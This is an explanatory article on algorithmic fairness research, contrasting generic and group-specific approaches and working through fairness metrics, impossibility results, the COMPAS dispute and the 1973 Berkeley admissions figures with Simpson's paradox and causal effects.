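# Group-specific and generic research on algorithmic fairness

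## Generic and group-specific fairness research

Algorithmic fairness is the study of whether automated decisions treat some groups of people worse than others, and how to prevent this. The field dates from around 2010 and draws mostly on computer science, with contributions from law, philosophy and the social sciences. Researchers study the prediction software that banks, courts, employers and universities use to decide whom to lend to, detain, interview or admit.

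Most research on algorithmic fairness is generic. It offers a measure or method that works for any group, and the user specifies the group, such as women, Black defendants or people over 40. Group-specific research starts from the disadvantage of one group and examines how it arises. Some researchers argue that the group-specific approach is better because it accounts for history and social causes. Their best-known example is gender in college admissions.

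### Scores, groups and the basic measures

A hypothetical college wants to admit applicants who will finish their degree. For each applicant, it has a set of features, such as school grades, test results and choice of course. Its developers fit an algorithm to the records of past students, and the algorithm turns a new applicant's features into a score between 0 and 1 that estimates their probability of finishing. The college then admits everyone who scores at or above a chosen threshold, say 0.5. Much lending and hiring software works the same way.

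To ask whether the result is fair, one has to compare groups. Wang (2025), in *Identities are not Interchangeable*, uses "axis" for a dimension such as gender or race, and "group" for a category on it, such as women. Suppose that 100 women and 100 men apply to the college, with these (invented) results:

| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 100 | 100 |
| Would finish the degree | 60 | 40 |
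| Admitted, and would finish | 48 | 32 |
| Admitted, but would not finish | 8 | 12 |
| Admitted in total | 56 | 44 |

The second row gives each group's base rate, meaning the share of its members who have the outcome that the algorithm predicts: 60% for women and 40% for men. (In real life nobody knows how the rejected applicants would have fared, which is a serious difficulty. Assume here that somebody does.)

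Demographic parity requires the college to admit both groups at the same rate. If Ŷ = 1 means "admitted" and A is the applicant's group, the condition is P(Ŷ = 1 | A = woman) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = man). The rates are 56% and 44%, so the college fails. Bian and You (2025), in *Fairness Research For Machine Learning Should Integrate Societal Considerations*, express the measure as the absolute difference between the two rates, which must stay within a small tolerance. They also give a ratio version, the "80% rule", which requires the disadvantaged group's rate to be at least 0.8 of the other group's. Since 44 divided by 56 is 0.79, the college narrowly fails that as well.

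The condition of equal error rates, which computer scientists usually call equalised odds, takes into account whether each applicant would have finished. The college can wrongly turn away somebody who would have finished or wrongly admit somebody who would not. It turns away 12 of the 60 women who would have finished and 8 of the 40 men who would have, or 20% of each group. It admits 8 of the 40 women who would not have finished and 12 of the 60 men who would not have, also 20% of each. The same decisions are therefore fair by this measure.

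Calibration requires a given score to mean the same thing in every group. If 20 women and 30 men score 0.7, then 14 of those women and 21 of those men should finish, which is 70% of each. Predictive parity is a similar check for yes-or-no decisions. The college fails this one too, because 86% of the women it admits would finish (48 of 56) but only 73% of the men (32 of 44). The same set of decisions therefore passes one test and fails two others. Bian and You note that such measures are often incompatible, so a researcher's choice of measure matters a great deal.

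Replacing "women" and "men" in the table with "under 40" and "over 40" changes none of the figures or verdicts.

### One formula for every group

Generic fairness research is deliberately indifferent to which groups the labels represent. A technical paper typically introduces the letter A near the beginning to stand for a protected attribute such as race or gender, with wording that Wang quotes as common, "A = 1 is the privileged group". The rest of the paper is about A. Bian and You follow the same convention, and they point out that most existing measures handle only one attribute at a time, usually with two values. The generic approach is attractive because developers can write the code once and run it on any column of the data.

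Generic treatment of groups is well established in fairness research. In a recent doctoral thesis, *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, Ferrara (2026) introduces demographic parity and equalised odds as constraints on groups that differ in "sensitive attributes like race, gender, or age". Ferrara criticises researchers for trusting single numbers that are mostly noise when a group is small, and for treating people as isolated data points when networks and rankings connect them. But the proposed remedy for the noise, a statistical test that adapts to group size, is equally generic. Wang, who argues that axes such as race and gender are not interchangeable, finds the same pattern in two comprehensive surveys of the field. Both surveys sort fairness methods in several ways, such as by whether they intervene before, during or after training, but not by axis.

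*15 Years of Algorithmic Fairness* (Lenders and Oloo, 2024) describes a study of whether Black taxpayers in the United States face more tax audits than other taxpayers. US audit rates depend partly on algorithmic decisions. Elzayn and colleagues, a team of computer scientists, economists, legal researchers and staff of the US Office of Tax Analysis, used real tax data and knowledge of how the tax system operates. The data did not record race, so they had to infer it. They then looked for ways to reduce the racial disparity within the tax authority's limits on money and time.

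Much of this study is still generic. The difference in audit rates between Black and non-Black taxpayers is the demographic parity measure, applied to audits instead of admissions. The study differs from generic research in where it began and what the researchers had to learn to do it. Group-specific research therefore doesn't conflict with generic measures in every respect, and its success in one case is not necessarily evidence against them.

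Some group-specific work questions the formula's inputs. In *Towards a Critical Race Methodology in Algorithmic Fairness*, Hanna, Denton and colleagues (2020) ask how data on race are produced. Their main case is COMPAS, a program that predicts whether defendants will reoffend. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica showed that its risk scores differed between Black and white defendants, and the dispute that followed became central to the field. The data came from Broward County in Florida, whose racial categories nearly matched those of the US census, except that the county treated "Hispanic" as a race and had no category for Pacific Islanders. When Hanna and colleagues asked one of the ProPublica journalists how the county had assigned defendants to these categories, he did not know. Police records of race can be based on what people say about themselves, on other state records, or on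 an official's quick visual judgement. Hanna and colleagues conclude that researchers who treat race as a fixed attribute of individuals play down the structural causes of unfairness. A researcher who writes "let A be race or gender" has little reason to ask how people were assigned to racial categories.

### How much research starts from a group

Lenders and Oloo searched two databases, Web of Science and the mainly legal HeinOnline, along with the proceedings of the two main AI ethics conferences, FAccT and AIES. The search returned 6,027 records, of which they kept 1,570 papers from computer science and law. Using titles and abstracts, they labelled each paper by hand according to the demographic group, application domain and technology it focused on.

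Lenders and Oloo gave a paper the demographic label only if it discussed historically or culturally grounded discrimination against the group. They did not count the many papers that propose a general method for removing bias and test it on a dataset with a column for sex or race.

By that rule, around 10% of the papers from 2023 focused on a particular demographic group, up from 2–6% in the years 2017 to 2019. Focusing on a particular domain, such as health or criminal justice, is much more common, and the share of papers that did so rose from 12% in 2016 to 28% in 2023. About 7% of computer scientists' papers focused on a demographic group. The review gives a share "14% higher" for legal scholars, which most likely means 14 percentage points, or roughly one paper in five. Race and gender received most of the attention. Only 8 papers over fifteen years dealt with disability, about half a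 percent of the total.

Intersectional groups, which combine two or more axes (Black women, for example), first appeared in two papers in 2019, and 18 more followed in 2022 and 2023 together. Even these papers may be less specific than they sound, because splitting A into four values instead of two is still the generic method. In *Factoring the Matrix of Domination*, Ovalle, Subramonian and colleagues (2023) reviewed 30 AI fairness papers that drew on intersectionality. They found that most reduced it to computing fairness metrics over smaller subgroups and left out the social context it is meant to describe.

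The 10% figure may be inaccurate. Lenders and Oloo acknowledge that titles and abstracts don't reveal everything in a paper, and one with a generic abstract may discuss sexism carefully in its body. The search terms may also have affected the figure. The query contained no terms for particular groups, and Lenders and Oloo dropped the phrase "bias in Machine Learning" because it brought in too many purely mathematical papers. Researchers who study language software tend to write "gender bias" where others would write "unfairness", so the search probably missed some of their work.

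A more recent review, *Bias is a Math Problem, AI Bias is a Technical Problem* (Ghosh and Wilson, 2025), examined 189 papers from four leading venues over ten years and found that 79.9% studied gender bias, 30.2% race or ethnicity, 20.6% age, 19.1% religion and 13.2% nationality. These percentages are not comparable with the 10% figure, because the review counted a paper under "gender" if it studied gender bias, even if it didn't discuss how women come to be worse off, and often it didn't. Of the 151 papers on gender, 138 treated it as strictly binary, commonly because the available datasets did. Some researchers said that gender was a running example and that extensions to other biases could come later. Ghosh and Wilson report that many chose gender because data with gender labels are plentiful. Such research is generic even though it uses gender data, and most of it would presumably have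 failed the stricter test behind the 10% figure.

The newest count, in *Whose fairness?* (Shrestha, Gautam and colleagues, 2026), does not show how much research is group-specific in the strict sense either. It sorts 692 papers on AI bias into five categories, of which general fairness and bias mitigation is by far the largest, with 46.1% of the papers. But the categories are fields of application and types of technology, so a paper on how doctors' records understate women's pain and a paper on a fairness measure for any group of patients would both be counted under health. The 2023 figure from Lenders and Oloo therefore remains the best available estimate. *Whose fairness?* does give a reason to care about the generic majority. General fairness papers are the most cited in the collection, and Shrestha and colleagues interpret this category as the source of the definitions and benchmarks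 that the applied fields adopt.

### What "doing better" could mean

Lenders and Oloo also believe there should be more group-specific work, because a researcher who concentrates on one group can consider the history and social forces behind discrimination against it. They cite a 2020 paper by Lily Hu and Issa Kohler-Hausmann on gender and college admissions, a subject for which the 1973 figures from the University of California, Berkeley, are a famous real case. They write that one should ask not only whether a college admits men and women at equal rates, but also why fewer women apply to science departments and how expectations about girls shaped the schooling and activities that appear on their applications.

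The argument is reasonable, but the review does not measure the advantage. Its tally of papers shows what researchers write about. Showing that one approach works better would require applying both to the same problem and comparing the results. Lenders and Oloo did not do this, since their aim was to map the field. They give well-chosen examples of group-specific studies that found something interesting, but no examples of studies that found nothing. "Better" could also mean at least three things, and evidence for one of them is not evidence for the others.

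Group-specific research could find harms that other researchers miss. The 8 papers on disability suggest that a lot of harm may be going unnoticed, possibly for one of two reasons. Researchers may not have applied the usual measures to disabled people, in which case a generic tool would be enough to find the harm. Or the harm may not show up even when researchers apply every standard measure to accurate data. Only the second reason would count against generic methods themselves.

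It could mean identifying the cause correctly. In the table above, the college admits 56 women and 44 men. The gap might come from differences in schooling, the courses that men and women choose, a feature that predicts success less well for men, or the way the college defines "finishing". The numbers are consistent with all of these. Someone who knows the history of a group will have a better idea of where to look, which is very useful. But people can accept a familiar story about discrimination before anybody has checked it against the alternatives, so the proposed cause should be judged by whether it survives that check.

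Or it could mean repairing the harm more effectively, which is the hardest of the three to show. Knowing the cause does not always help. A college cannot change what its applicants heard about science at the age of twelve, but it can change an admission threshold immediately, which will close a gap in admission rates whatever caused it. A fair comparison would apply a tailored remedy and a general one to the same people and record the effects on the group, on everyone else, and on the accuracy of the predictions. There is little evidence from real use for either kind of remedy. Of the 189 papers that Ghosh and Wilson reviewed, 163 proposed a new method for removing bias or a new benchmark, and only 20 included recommendations for applying their findings in a real system.

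## What a generic fairness measure can and cannot detect

The admission decisions in the college example have equal error rates but fail predictive parity. A better algorithm would have had the same problem unless it never admitted anyone who later dropped out. Simple algebra shows that the common fairness measures conflict when two groups have different base rates.

### Why the measures conflict

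For a program that flags people as likely to reoffend, the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of people it flags among those who would not reoffend. The false negative rate (FNR) is the share it misses among those who would reoffend. The positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of flagged people who reoffend. Predictive parity means that the PPV is the same in both groups.

In a group of N people with base rate p, pN people will reoffend, and the program correctly flags (1 − FNR) × pN of them. For every correct flag there are (1 − PPV)/PPV false ones. Dividing the number of false flags by the (1 − p)N people who will not reoffend gives a formula that Chouldechova (2017) published in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*:

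FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

The formula follows from the definitions alone, so it holds for any yes-or-no rule. Suppose the program has a PPV of 0.6 and an FNR of 0.3 in two groups of 300 people each, with base rates of 50% and 30%. In the first group, 150 people will reoffend and the program flags 105 of them. For 60% of its flags to be correct, it must also flag 70 of the 150 people who will not reoffend, a false positive rate of 47%. In the second group, it correctly flags 63 of 90 people and wrongly flags 42 of 210, a false positive rate of 20%. People who will not reoffend are therefore more than twice as likely to be flagged in the first group as in the second, even though the PPV and FNR are the same in both.

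In the dispute over COMPAS, ProPublica found that among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have been labelled high-risk. Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, replied that the label was equally reliable for both groups. Both were right. In the data that Chouldechova analysed, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended within two years, so the odds of reoffending, p/(1 − p), were 1.04 and 0.64. If the positive predictive value and false negative rate were equal across the groups, the false positive rate would have to be about 1.6 times as high for Black defendants. COMPAS also missed a smaller share of Black reoffenders than of white ones, which widens the gap in false positive rates.

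Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar theorem for scores. They required calibration in each group, and they also required that people who have the outcome get the same average score in both groups, as must people who do not have it. Smola and Smola (2026), in *The Pokémon Theorem*, use averages to prove results of this kind, and the argument is short. Call the two average scores a and b. Calibration makes a group's average score equal to its base rate, so p = pa + (1 − p)b in each group. Subtracting one group's equation from the other's gives

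p₁ − p₂ = (p₁ − p₂)(a − b)

If the base rates differ, a − b must be 1. Since scores run from 0 to 1, everyone with the outcome must score 1 and everyone without it must score 0. The three conditions can therefore hold together only if the base rates are equal or the predictions are perfect.

Demographic parity conflicts with equal error rates for a similar reason. The college's error rates are the same for women and men, but a larger share of the women would finish, so it admits a larger share of them. Bargh (2026), in *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds*, recommends comparing base rates before enforcing demographic parity.

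None of these proofs depends on who the groups are. Kleinberg and colleagues number them 1 and 2, and they point out that the result applies to human decision-makers as much as to software. This breadth is the great strength of general theory. The same conflict arises when a bank scores older and younger borrowers, but somebody who had studied only race and criminal justice might have blamed it on COMPAS or on American courts. Researchers studying educational and employment tests had already found such conflicts in the 1960s and 1970s.

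The theorems concern exact equality, so the conflict is often milder in practice than they suggest. If the PPV in the example above were 0.9 instead of 0.6, the false positive rates would be 7.8% and 3.3%, a gap of less than five points. In *The Possibility of Fairness*, Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023) tested models on five real datasets and found that many come close to equality on FPR, FNR and PPV together, even when base rates differ moderately. This can be easier when only a limited number of people can be selected. They suggest that a difference of 2, 5 or even 10 points may be acceptable, depending on the use, but a five-point gap in decisions about jail could affect many people.

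Base rates can also change. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026) models people who adjust their behaviour in response to the decision rule, and proves that a rule can then satisfy both predictive parity and equal error rates.

Running more tests would not certify that an algorithm is fair. Smola and Smola prove that if the groups' data differ at all, an algorithm that passes every test on a finite list will still fail some other test. That failure may not matter, because their definition counts any difference between the groups in the average of any function of the features, including how many applicants play chess. Deciding which differences matter requires knowing where they come from.

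### Three sources of the same gap

Rambachan, Kleinberg and colleagues (2020), in *An Economic Perspective on Algorithmic Fairness*, split the gap between two groups' average predictions into three parts:

gap in predictions = difference in base rates + difference in measurement error + difference in estimation error

The base rates here are for the outcome the decision-maker cares about. Measurement error is the difference between that outcome and what the records show. Estimation error is the difference between what the records show and what the algorithm predicts.

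Suppose three engineering colleges each use an algorithm to predict each student's chance of graduating, and at all three the average prediction is 60% for men and 50% for women.

| | College A | College B | College C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men who would finish | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Women who would finish | 50% | 60% | 60% |
| Men recorded as finishing | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Women recorded as finishing | 50% | 50% | 60% |
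| Average prediction for men | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Average prediction for women | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Source of the gap | Base rates | Measurement error | Estimation error |

At College A, the predictions are correct. Local girls' schools teach less advanced mathematics, and more women drop out as a result. Adjusting the algorithm would not teach these women the mathematics they missed, but the college could teach it in the first year, or somebody could improve the schools.

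College B counts students as finishing only if they graduate within four years. One woman in ten takes a year out to have a child and graduates in the fifth year, so the records list her as a dropout. Counting late graduates would correct the records.

College C has good records, but few women have studied there. Its algorithm learned mostly from men's records and undervalues combinations of school subjects that are common among women. The college needs more data on women, or a model that fits them better.

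If the scores have the same distribution at all three colleges, demographic parity gives the same result for each and would lead each to admit more women. At B and C, this would roughly cancel a mistake. College A would admit some women who are less likely to finish than men it turns away. There may be good reasons to do that, but they differ from the reasons at B and C, and the women would still lack the mathematics.

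Other generic measures can do better. A calibration check reveals the problem at College C, because women with an average prediction of 50% finish at a recorded rate of 60%. But the records and predictions at A and B could be identical in every row, so no measure calculated from them can distinguish the two colleges. Somebody has to find out that women are leaving and coming back. A researcher who has studied how motherhood interrupts education would probably think to ask, but so might a registrar's clerk who has never read anything about gender. The formula has three parts, but estimating their sizes takes knowledge from outside the data, and knowing the group is one good way to get it.

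Some evidence suggests that this problem affects real audits. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) describes a study by Sariola and colleagues, who resampled hiring data until the groups had equal base rates. The usual measures then indicated parity, but a disparity of about 10% remained when the researchers measured it using data from audit studies, in which employers receive applications that differ only in a sign of the applicant's group, such as a name.

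However, knowing that a group has suffered discrimination does not tell a researcher whether an algorithm will err for or against that group. Rambachan and colleagues show that, contrary to a common assumption, discrimination against a group in the training data can lead an algorithm to favour that group. Suppose that judges are stricter with Black defendants and release only those who seem especially safe. An algorithm trained on released defendants will then favour Black defendants, because those who were released were lower risk than the released white defendants. This result requires that the data exclude defendants whom judges detained, and that judges have information the algorithm lacks. Under those conditions, the more the judges discriminate, the more the algorithm favours Black defendants.

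### Accurate predictions and separate thresholds

Most computer scientists treat fairness as a constraint and look for the most accurate algorithm that satisfies it. Many economists prefer not to alter the predictions. Rambachan and colleagues treat fairness as one of the decision-maker's goals. They argue that a decision-maker who cares about equality has reason to change who gets selected, but not to discard information about who is likely to succeed.

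Gans (2025), in *Algorithmic Fairness*, sets out the method. The algorithm uses all the available data, including group membership, to make the best predictions it can. The decision-maker then gives each group a welfare weight, which is how much a success in that group counts, and fills the available places to maximise the weighted total of successes. This amounts to a separate threshold for each group. If men have a weight of 1 and a cutoff of 0.5, and women have a weight of 1.25, a college should admit women who score above 0.5/1.25, or 0.4.

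Gans argues that this method can reproduce the results of any algorithm under the usual fairness constraints, and can often improve on them, because it wastes no information. It also makes the value judgement public. A college that sets a weight of 1.25 has to defend that number, whereas a constraint inside the software is easy to overlook. (Such thresholds are not always legal. US colleges, for instance, may no longer use race in this way.)

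Separate thresholds have drawbacks that depend on the goal. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) reports a simulation of two groups with base rates of 50% and 30% and a score calibrated in both. At any common threshold, the group with the higher base rate had more false positives. Lowering the other group's threshold to 0.30 raised its false positive rate to 26.9%, equal to the first group's. If a flag means detention, this change detains more harmless people from the second group and helps nobody in the first.

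The method is generic, and it needs the same outside knowledge as the measures do. At College B, even the most accurate possible algorithm would predict the wrong thing. A lower threshold for women could offset the error, but the college would have to know how large the error is to set the threshold correctly. Rambachan and colleagues acknowledge that data scientists often choose the outcome for convenience, and give the example of a US health algorithm that predicted the cost of care instead of illness. The welfare weights also depend on reasons outside the formula. A college might give women extra weight because their schools failed them, or because it wants more female engineers.

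In *Algorithm Design*, Liang, Lu and colleagues (2024) ask when fairness and accuracy conflict. They compare algorithms by their error rates for two groups. They call an algorithm more accurate if both error rates are lower, and fairer if the difference between them is smaller. The fairness–accuracy frontier consists of the algorithms for which no alternative is both more accurate and fairer.

The shape of the frontier depends on the data. The data are "group-balanced" if the best algorithm for each group makes fewer errors for that group than for the other. For example, the best algorithm for women might have error rates of 10% for women and 20% for men, and the best for men the reverse. A compromise between the two algorithms has equal error rates, and reaching equality never requires making both groups worse off. The data are "group-skewed" if one group has the higher error rate even under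 its own best algorithm. For example, the best algorithm for women might have error rates of 20% for women and 12% for men. Since the rate for women can't go below 20%, equality requires raising the rate for men to at least 20%, and may require raising both rates, for instance to 22%.

Data can be skewed when the same information is more accurate for one group than for another. Liang and colleagues cite a finding that SAT scores, from the main US college admission test, predict college grades better for richer students than for poorer ones. Their theory also applies to the debate about dropping such tests. Suppose a regulator controls what data a college sees, and can blur the data as well as ban them. Banning test scores then makes things worse by any standard that values both accuracy and fairness if the college may also know applicants' groups, but a ban is sometimes the best choice if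 it may not. It would be hard to reach this conclusion by studying one group's history.

But the history affects how to interpret the frontier. Liang and colleagues take the groups as given, and they note that even perfect predictions would not address the historical inequities behind different base rates. College A could be exactly on the frontier even if the girls' schools still neglected mathematics.

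Economists often explain fairness with examples about gender, which can make their work look more group-specific than it is. Cowgill and Tucker (2019), in *Economics, Fairness and Algorithmic Bias*, write mostly about gender bias in hiring. Their main test, from the economist Gary Becker, compares the productivity of the last man and the last woman hired. If the woman is more productive, the firm has been holding women to a higher standard. They say that analogous ideas apply to other settings and biases, including a preference for graduates of elite colleges. They are probably right about the test, since it uses no facts specific to women. It does require a correct measure of productivity, and they note that the choice of measure may be a matter of opinion. A university could aim for good grades, good jobs or generous alumni, and each aim would lead to a different conclusion about bias.

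### Fair to whom?

Kasy (2024), in *Algorithmic Bias and Racial Inequality*, makes the more basic objection that most fairness measures describe what the decision-maker wants. Kasy imagines a company whose algorithm predicts how much each employee will add to profits. It passes over two Black employees because one seems likely to have children and the other to look after elderly relatives, which could limit their hours. An economist testifies that there was no discrimination, since the algorithm was maximising profits. In a second story, a university applies different cutoffs to make up for minority students' historical underrepresentation, and an auditor concludes that it is biased.

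Under the standard definitions, a firm fails predictive parity if the women it hires turn out to be more productive than the men. It could also earn more by hiring more women, so a firm that is unfair in this sense forgoes profit. Kasy proves that as predictions approach perfection, profits approach their maximum, and predictive parity and equal error rates both come close to holding. The conflict between these measures then disappears, but the employees who were passed over are no better off. Demographic parity is an exception because it ignores productivity.

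Kasy would instead estimate how a decision rule affects people's welfare, and give more weight to gains for the worse off. This can give different answers from any parity measure. If one group starts out poorer and admission benefits everyone equally, admitting both groups at the same rate leaves the welfare gap unchanged. Liang and Lu (2024) also conclude that the two approaches are fundamentally different. They compare the criteria in fairness research with the choices of someone who does not know which position in society they will occupy.

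The welfare approach could detect harms that the usual measures miss, but it is much harder to apply. A college would need to estimate how admission changes people's lives by comparing similar applicants whom it admitted and rejected. If it admits everybody above a threshold and nobody below, it has no such applicants to compare. Somebody must also decide whether welfare means income, health, legal rights or something else.

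Kasy writes about race but says that most of the argument applies equally to gender, ethnicity and religion, so this method is also generic. It still leaves room for group-specific research. Kasy argues that reducing inequality requires understanding the mechanisms that produce it, because these determine which policies will work. A welfare measure might show that women at College A and College B are equally badly off, but not that one college needs a mathematics course and the other a new definition of "finished".

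### What abstraction leaves out

Computer scientists learn early to describe a system by its inputs and outputs and to ignore everything else, a habit called abstraction. In *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems*, Selbst, boyd and colleagues (2019) argue that this habit misleads people who study fairness. They see fairness as a property of social and legal systems, such as courts and workplaces, and think that looking for it in a piece of software is a mistake.

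One example is a risk score that comes with a guarantee about racial disparities. The guarantee assumes that judges follow the score. If judges overrule it more readily for one race, the guarantee no longer holds. Another example comes from employment law. An employer who fires somebody because of race or gender breaks the law, while one who fires the same person for another reason may not. The outcome is identical, so a measure based only on outcomes cannot distinguish the two cases.

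Fairness measures can also miss harms that fall on everyone a system assesses. *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?* (Narayanan, 2026) gives the example of software that scores job applicants on recorded video interviews or simple games. Employers use these tools mainly to fill low-paid jobs, such as those in shops and call centres, and there is little evidence that the tools predict job performance. A vendor could pass every audit for racial and gender bias, but poorer people would still be the ones who have to undergo these automated assessments.

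Most of this criticism concerns institutions rather than groups. A researcher could study in detail how judges respond to risk scores and still define the group generically, as in "let A be race or gender". The argument for group-specific research also requires that the missing context differ between groups. *Fairness in Information Access Systems* (2021) makes this claim about sexism and anti-Black racism, which both count as problems of "group fairness" although different legal and social processes have sustained them. *Algorithmic Fairness from a Non-ideal Perspective* (Fazelpour and Lipton, 2020) gives an example from US higher education, where Asian students are overrepresented compared with white students despite a history of discrimination, while Black students are underrepresented because of one. Demographic parity treats both disparities as violations.

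A defender of abstraction can reply that every model leaves things out, and that what matters is whether the omission changes the answer. Kleinberg and colleagues could prove a theorem about every pair of groups only because they ignored what makes each pair different. Selbst and colleagues concede a good deal of this. They call abstraction essential to computer science and say that modelling everyone and everything around an algorithm would lose the benefits of abstraction. They recommend including at least one social element, such as the judge, which a modeller can do without giving up mathematics.

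The defender can also say that a measure can be useful without explaining a gap. Fazelpour and Lipton agree that measures can alert people to disparities that deserve investigation, and Narayanan accepts them as diagnostics but not as constraints to satisfy. College B would not have looked into its records if nobody had noticed the ten-point gap.

The danger is greater when developers treat parity as the goal. Fazelpour and Lipton describe an experiment with real data on applicants to a graduate programme in computer science. The algorithm could not use gender directly, but it had to admit men and women at equal rates. It did so by favouring applicants in subfields that attract more women, such as human–computer interaction, over applicants in fields such as machine learning. The result was fair by this measure, even though women who wanted to study machine learning, where there were fewest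 women to begin with, were less likely to get in.

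## The Berkeley admissions figures and what lies behind them

Applicants' choice of subject also lies behind the best-known admissions figures in fairness research. For the autumn of 1973, the University of California, Berkeley, decided on 12,763 applications to its 101 graduate departments. It admitted 3,738 of 8,442 men (44.3%) and 1,494 of 4,321 women (34.6%). If men and women had been equally likely to get in, about 277 more women would have been admitted, and a shortfall that large almost never happens by chance.

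Three members of the university's staff, Bickel, Hammel and O'Connell (1975), investigated the shortfall in *Sex Bias in Graduate Admissions*. They reasoned that some departments must be responsible, because faculty in each department mainly decide whom to admit. They could check 85 departments, since the other 16 had no female applicants or turned nobody away. Four of the 85 had admitted significantly fewer women than expected, with a total shortfall of 26, and six had admitted significantly fewer men than expected, with a total shortfall of 64.

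Even some of those four results may be due to chance. About 7 in 10,000 fair departments would look as bad for women as the worst one did, but among 85 fair departments, the probability that at least one would look that bad is about 6%.

Bickel and colleagues then calculated how many women the whole campus would be expected to admit. They multiplied the number of women who applied to each department by that department's overall admission rate and added up the results. The expected total was 1,433, and Berkeley had admitted 1,493, or 60 more. For the four previous years, the same calculation gave differences ranging from 4 fewer women than expected to 25 more, all small enough to be due to chance. They concluded that the campus as a whole had not discriminated against female applicants.

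They did find two departments that had admitted noticeably fewer women than expected over the five years. In one, the likely reason was a drive to recruit students from ethnic minorities. Most of the minority students the department admitted were men, so the share of women fell for a time.

### How equal treatment produces unequal totals

Suppose a college has two departments. The first admits 60% of its applicants and the second admits 20%, and neither pays any attention to sex. A thousand men and a thousand women apply, but they choose differently:

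| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Applied to the first department | 800 | 200 |
| Admitted there (60%) | 480 | 120 |
| Applied to the second department | 200 | 800 |
| Admitted there (20%) | 40 | 160 |
| Admitted in total | 520 (52%) | 280 (28%) |

The college admits 52% of men and 28% of women, although each department treats them identically. Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern in the combined figures disappears or reverses within the separate parts.

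Berkeley's applicants were divided in much the same way. Women made up almost two-thirds of the applicants to English but only 2% of those to mechanical engineering, and the departments that attracted many women tended to be harder to get into. Freedman, Pisani and Purves (1998), in a textbook section also titled *Sex Bias in Graduate Admissions*, give the figures for the six largest departments:

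| Department | Men admitted | Women admitted | Male applicants | Female applicants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 62% | 82% | 825 | 108 |
| B | 63% | 68% | 560 | 25 |
| C | 37% | 34% | 325 | 593 |
| D | 33% | 35% | 417 | 375 |
| E | 28% | 24% | 191 | 393 |
| F | 6% | 7% | 373 | 341 |
| Total | 45% | 30% | 2,691 | 1,835 |

Four of the six departments admitted women at a higher rate than men, but the overall admission rate was 15 percentage points higher for men. About half of the men applied to A or B, the two departments easiest to get into, compared with only 7% of the women.

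### Direct and indirect effects

A simple causal model of the Berkeley case has three variables: the applicant's sex, the department they apply to, and the decision. Sex influences the choice of department, which influences the decision because some departments admit a larger share of applicants than others. Sex may also influence the decision directly, if a committee treats men and women differently. The direct effect is the part of the gap that comes from this different treatment, and the indirect effect is the part that comes from the choice of department.

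Different effects can produce the same overall gap. *Causal Fairness Analysis* (Plečko and Bareinboim, 2022) describes two models of a college where 70% of men and 50% of women apply to science and the rest apply to arts. In one model, science admits 80% of its applicants and arts admits 10%, regardless of sex, so 59% of men and 45% of women get in. In the other, the department makes no difference, and the college admits 24% of men and 10% of women. The gap is 14 points in both. A court that saw only this number could not tell a college that ignores sex from one that discriminates openly. Comparing men and women within each department would distinguish the two, and that comparison is as generic as demographic parity.

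To measure the direct effect for the whole college, one can imagine that every woman applies to the same department as before but writes "male" on the form. The change in women's admission rate is the natural direct effect:

Σ_d [P(A=1|d,s′) − P(A=1|d,s)] · P(d|s)

Here A = 1 means "admitted" (A no longer stands for the group), d is a department, s is women and s′ is men. For each department, the formula subtracts women's admission rate from men's and multiplies the difference by the share of women who apply there, then adds up the results. In the two-department example, both differences are zero, so the direct effect is zero.

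The natural indirect effect is how much women's admission rate would change if women chose departments as men do but committees still treated them as women. In the example this is 0.6 × (0.8 − 0.2) + 0.2 × (0.2 − 0.8) = 0.24, which is the whole 24-point gap.

The direct effect can also be zero when one department favours men and another favours women, as Bhadane, Mooij and colleagues (2025) point out in *Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data*. Suppose the first department admits 60% of men but only 40% of women, while the second admits 20% of men and 25% of women. The first department contributes 0.20 × 0.2 = 0.04 and the second contributes −0.05 × 0.8 = −0.04, so the direct effect is zero. The college still admits 52% of men and 28% of women, as before, but a woman who applies to the first department now has a much worse chance than a man.

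The figures for the six largest departments show this kind of cancellation. If women had been admitted at men's rates in each department, they would have had about 34 fewer places in A, B, D and F and about 34 more in C and E, so the natural direct effect is almost exactly zero. The gaps of 3 and 4 points in C and E are weak evidence of bias because they could easily be chance, but the 20-point gap in favour of women in A could not easily be.

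The answer also depends on whose choices of department the calculation uses. If men had applied to the same departments but been admitted at the women's rate in each, their overall admission rate would have risen by about 7 points, because far more men than women applied to department A. Freedman and colleagues weight each department by its total number of applicants and get average admission rates of 39% for men and 43% for women. Three reasonable calculations put women's advantage at 0, 4 and 7 points. None suggests discrimination against women overall, but looking for discrimination requires examining each department separately.

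### Causes that nobody recorded

Comparing men and women within a department is informative only if they are otherwise similar. Bickel and colleagues assumed that male and female applicants in each field were equally qualified. They considered checking this against grades and test scores, but saw enormous practical difficulties.

The statistician William Kruskal raised a related objection in an exchange with Bickel published in 1977. If something unrecorded influenced both which department people chose and whether they got in, comparing admission rates within departments would give the wrong answer. Kruskal's example was state of residence. To illustrate, the invented figures below assume that Department 1 prefers Californians and Department 2 prefers people from elsewhere.

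| | Admitted to Department 1 | Admitted to Department 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Californian men | 20 of 25 (80%) | 30 of 75 (40%) |
| Other men | 30 of 75 (40%) | 20 of 25 (80%) |
| All men | 50 of 100 | 50 of 100 |
| Californian women | 45 of 75 (60%) | 5 of 25 (20%) |
| Other women | 5 of 25 (20%) | 45 of 75 (60%) |
| All women | 50 of 100 | 50 of 100 |

Both departments admit half of the men and half of the women, so an investigator without data on residence would find nothing wrong. Yet in both departments a woman's chance of admission is 20 percentage points lower than that of a man from the same state. The overall rates don't reveal this discrimination because most of the women, but only a minority of the men, applied to the department that favors their own home state. Women might well do this if they expected discrimination and applied only where they had a good chance.

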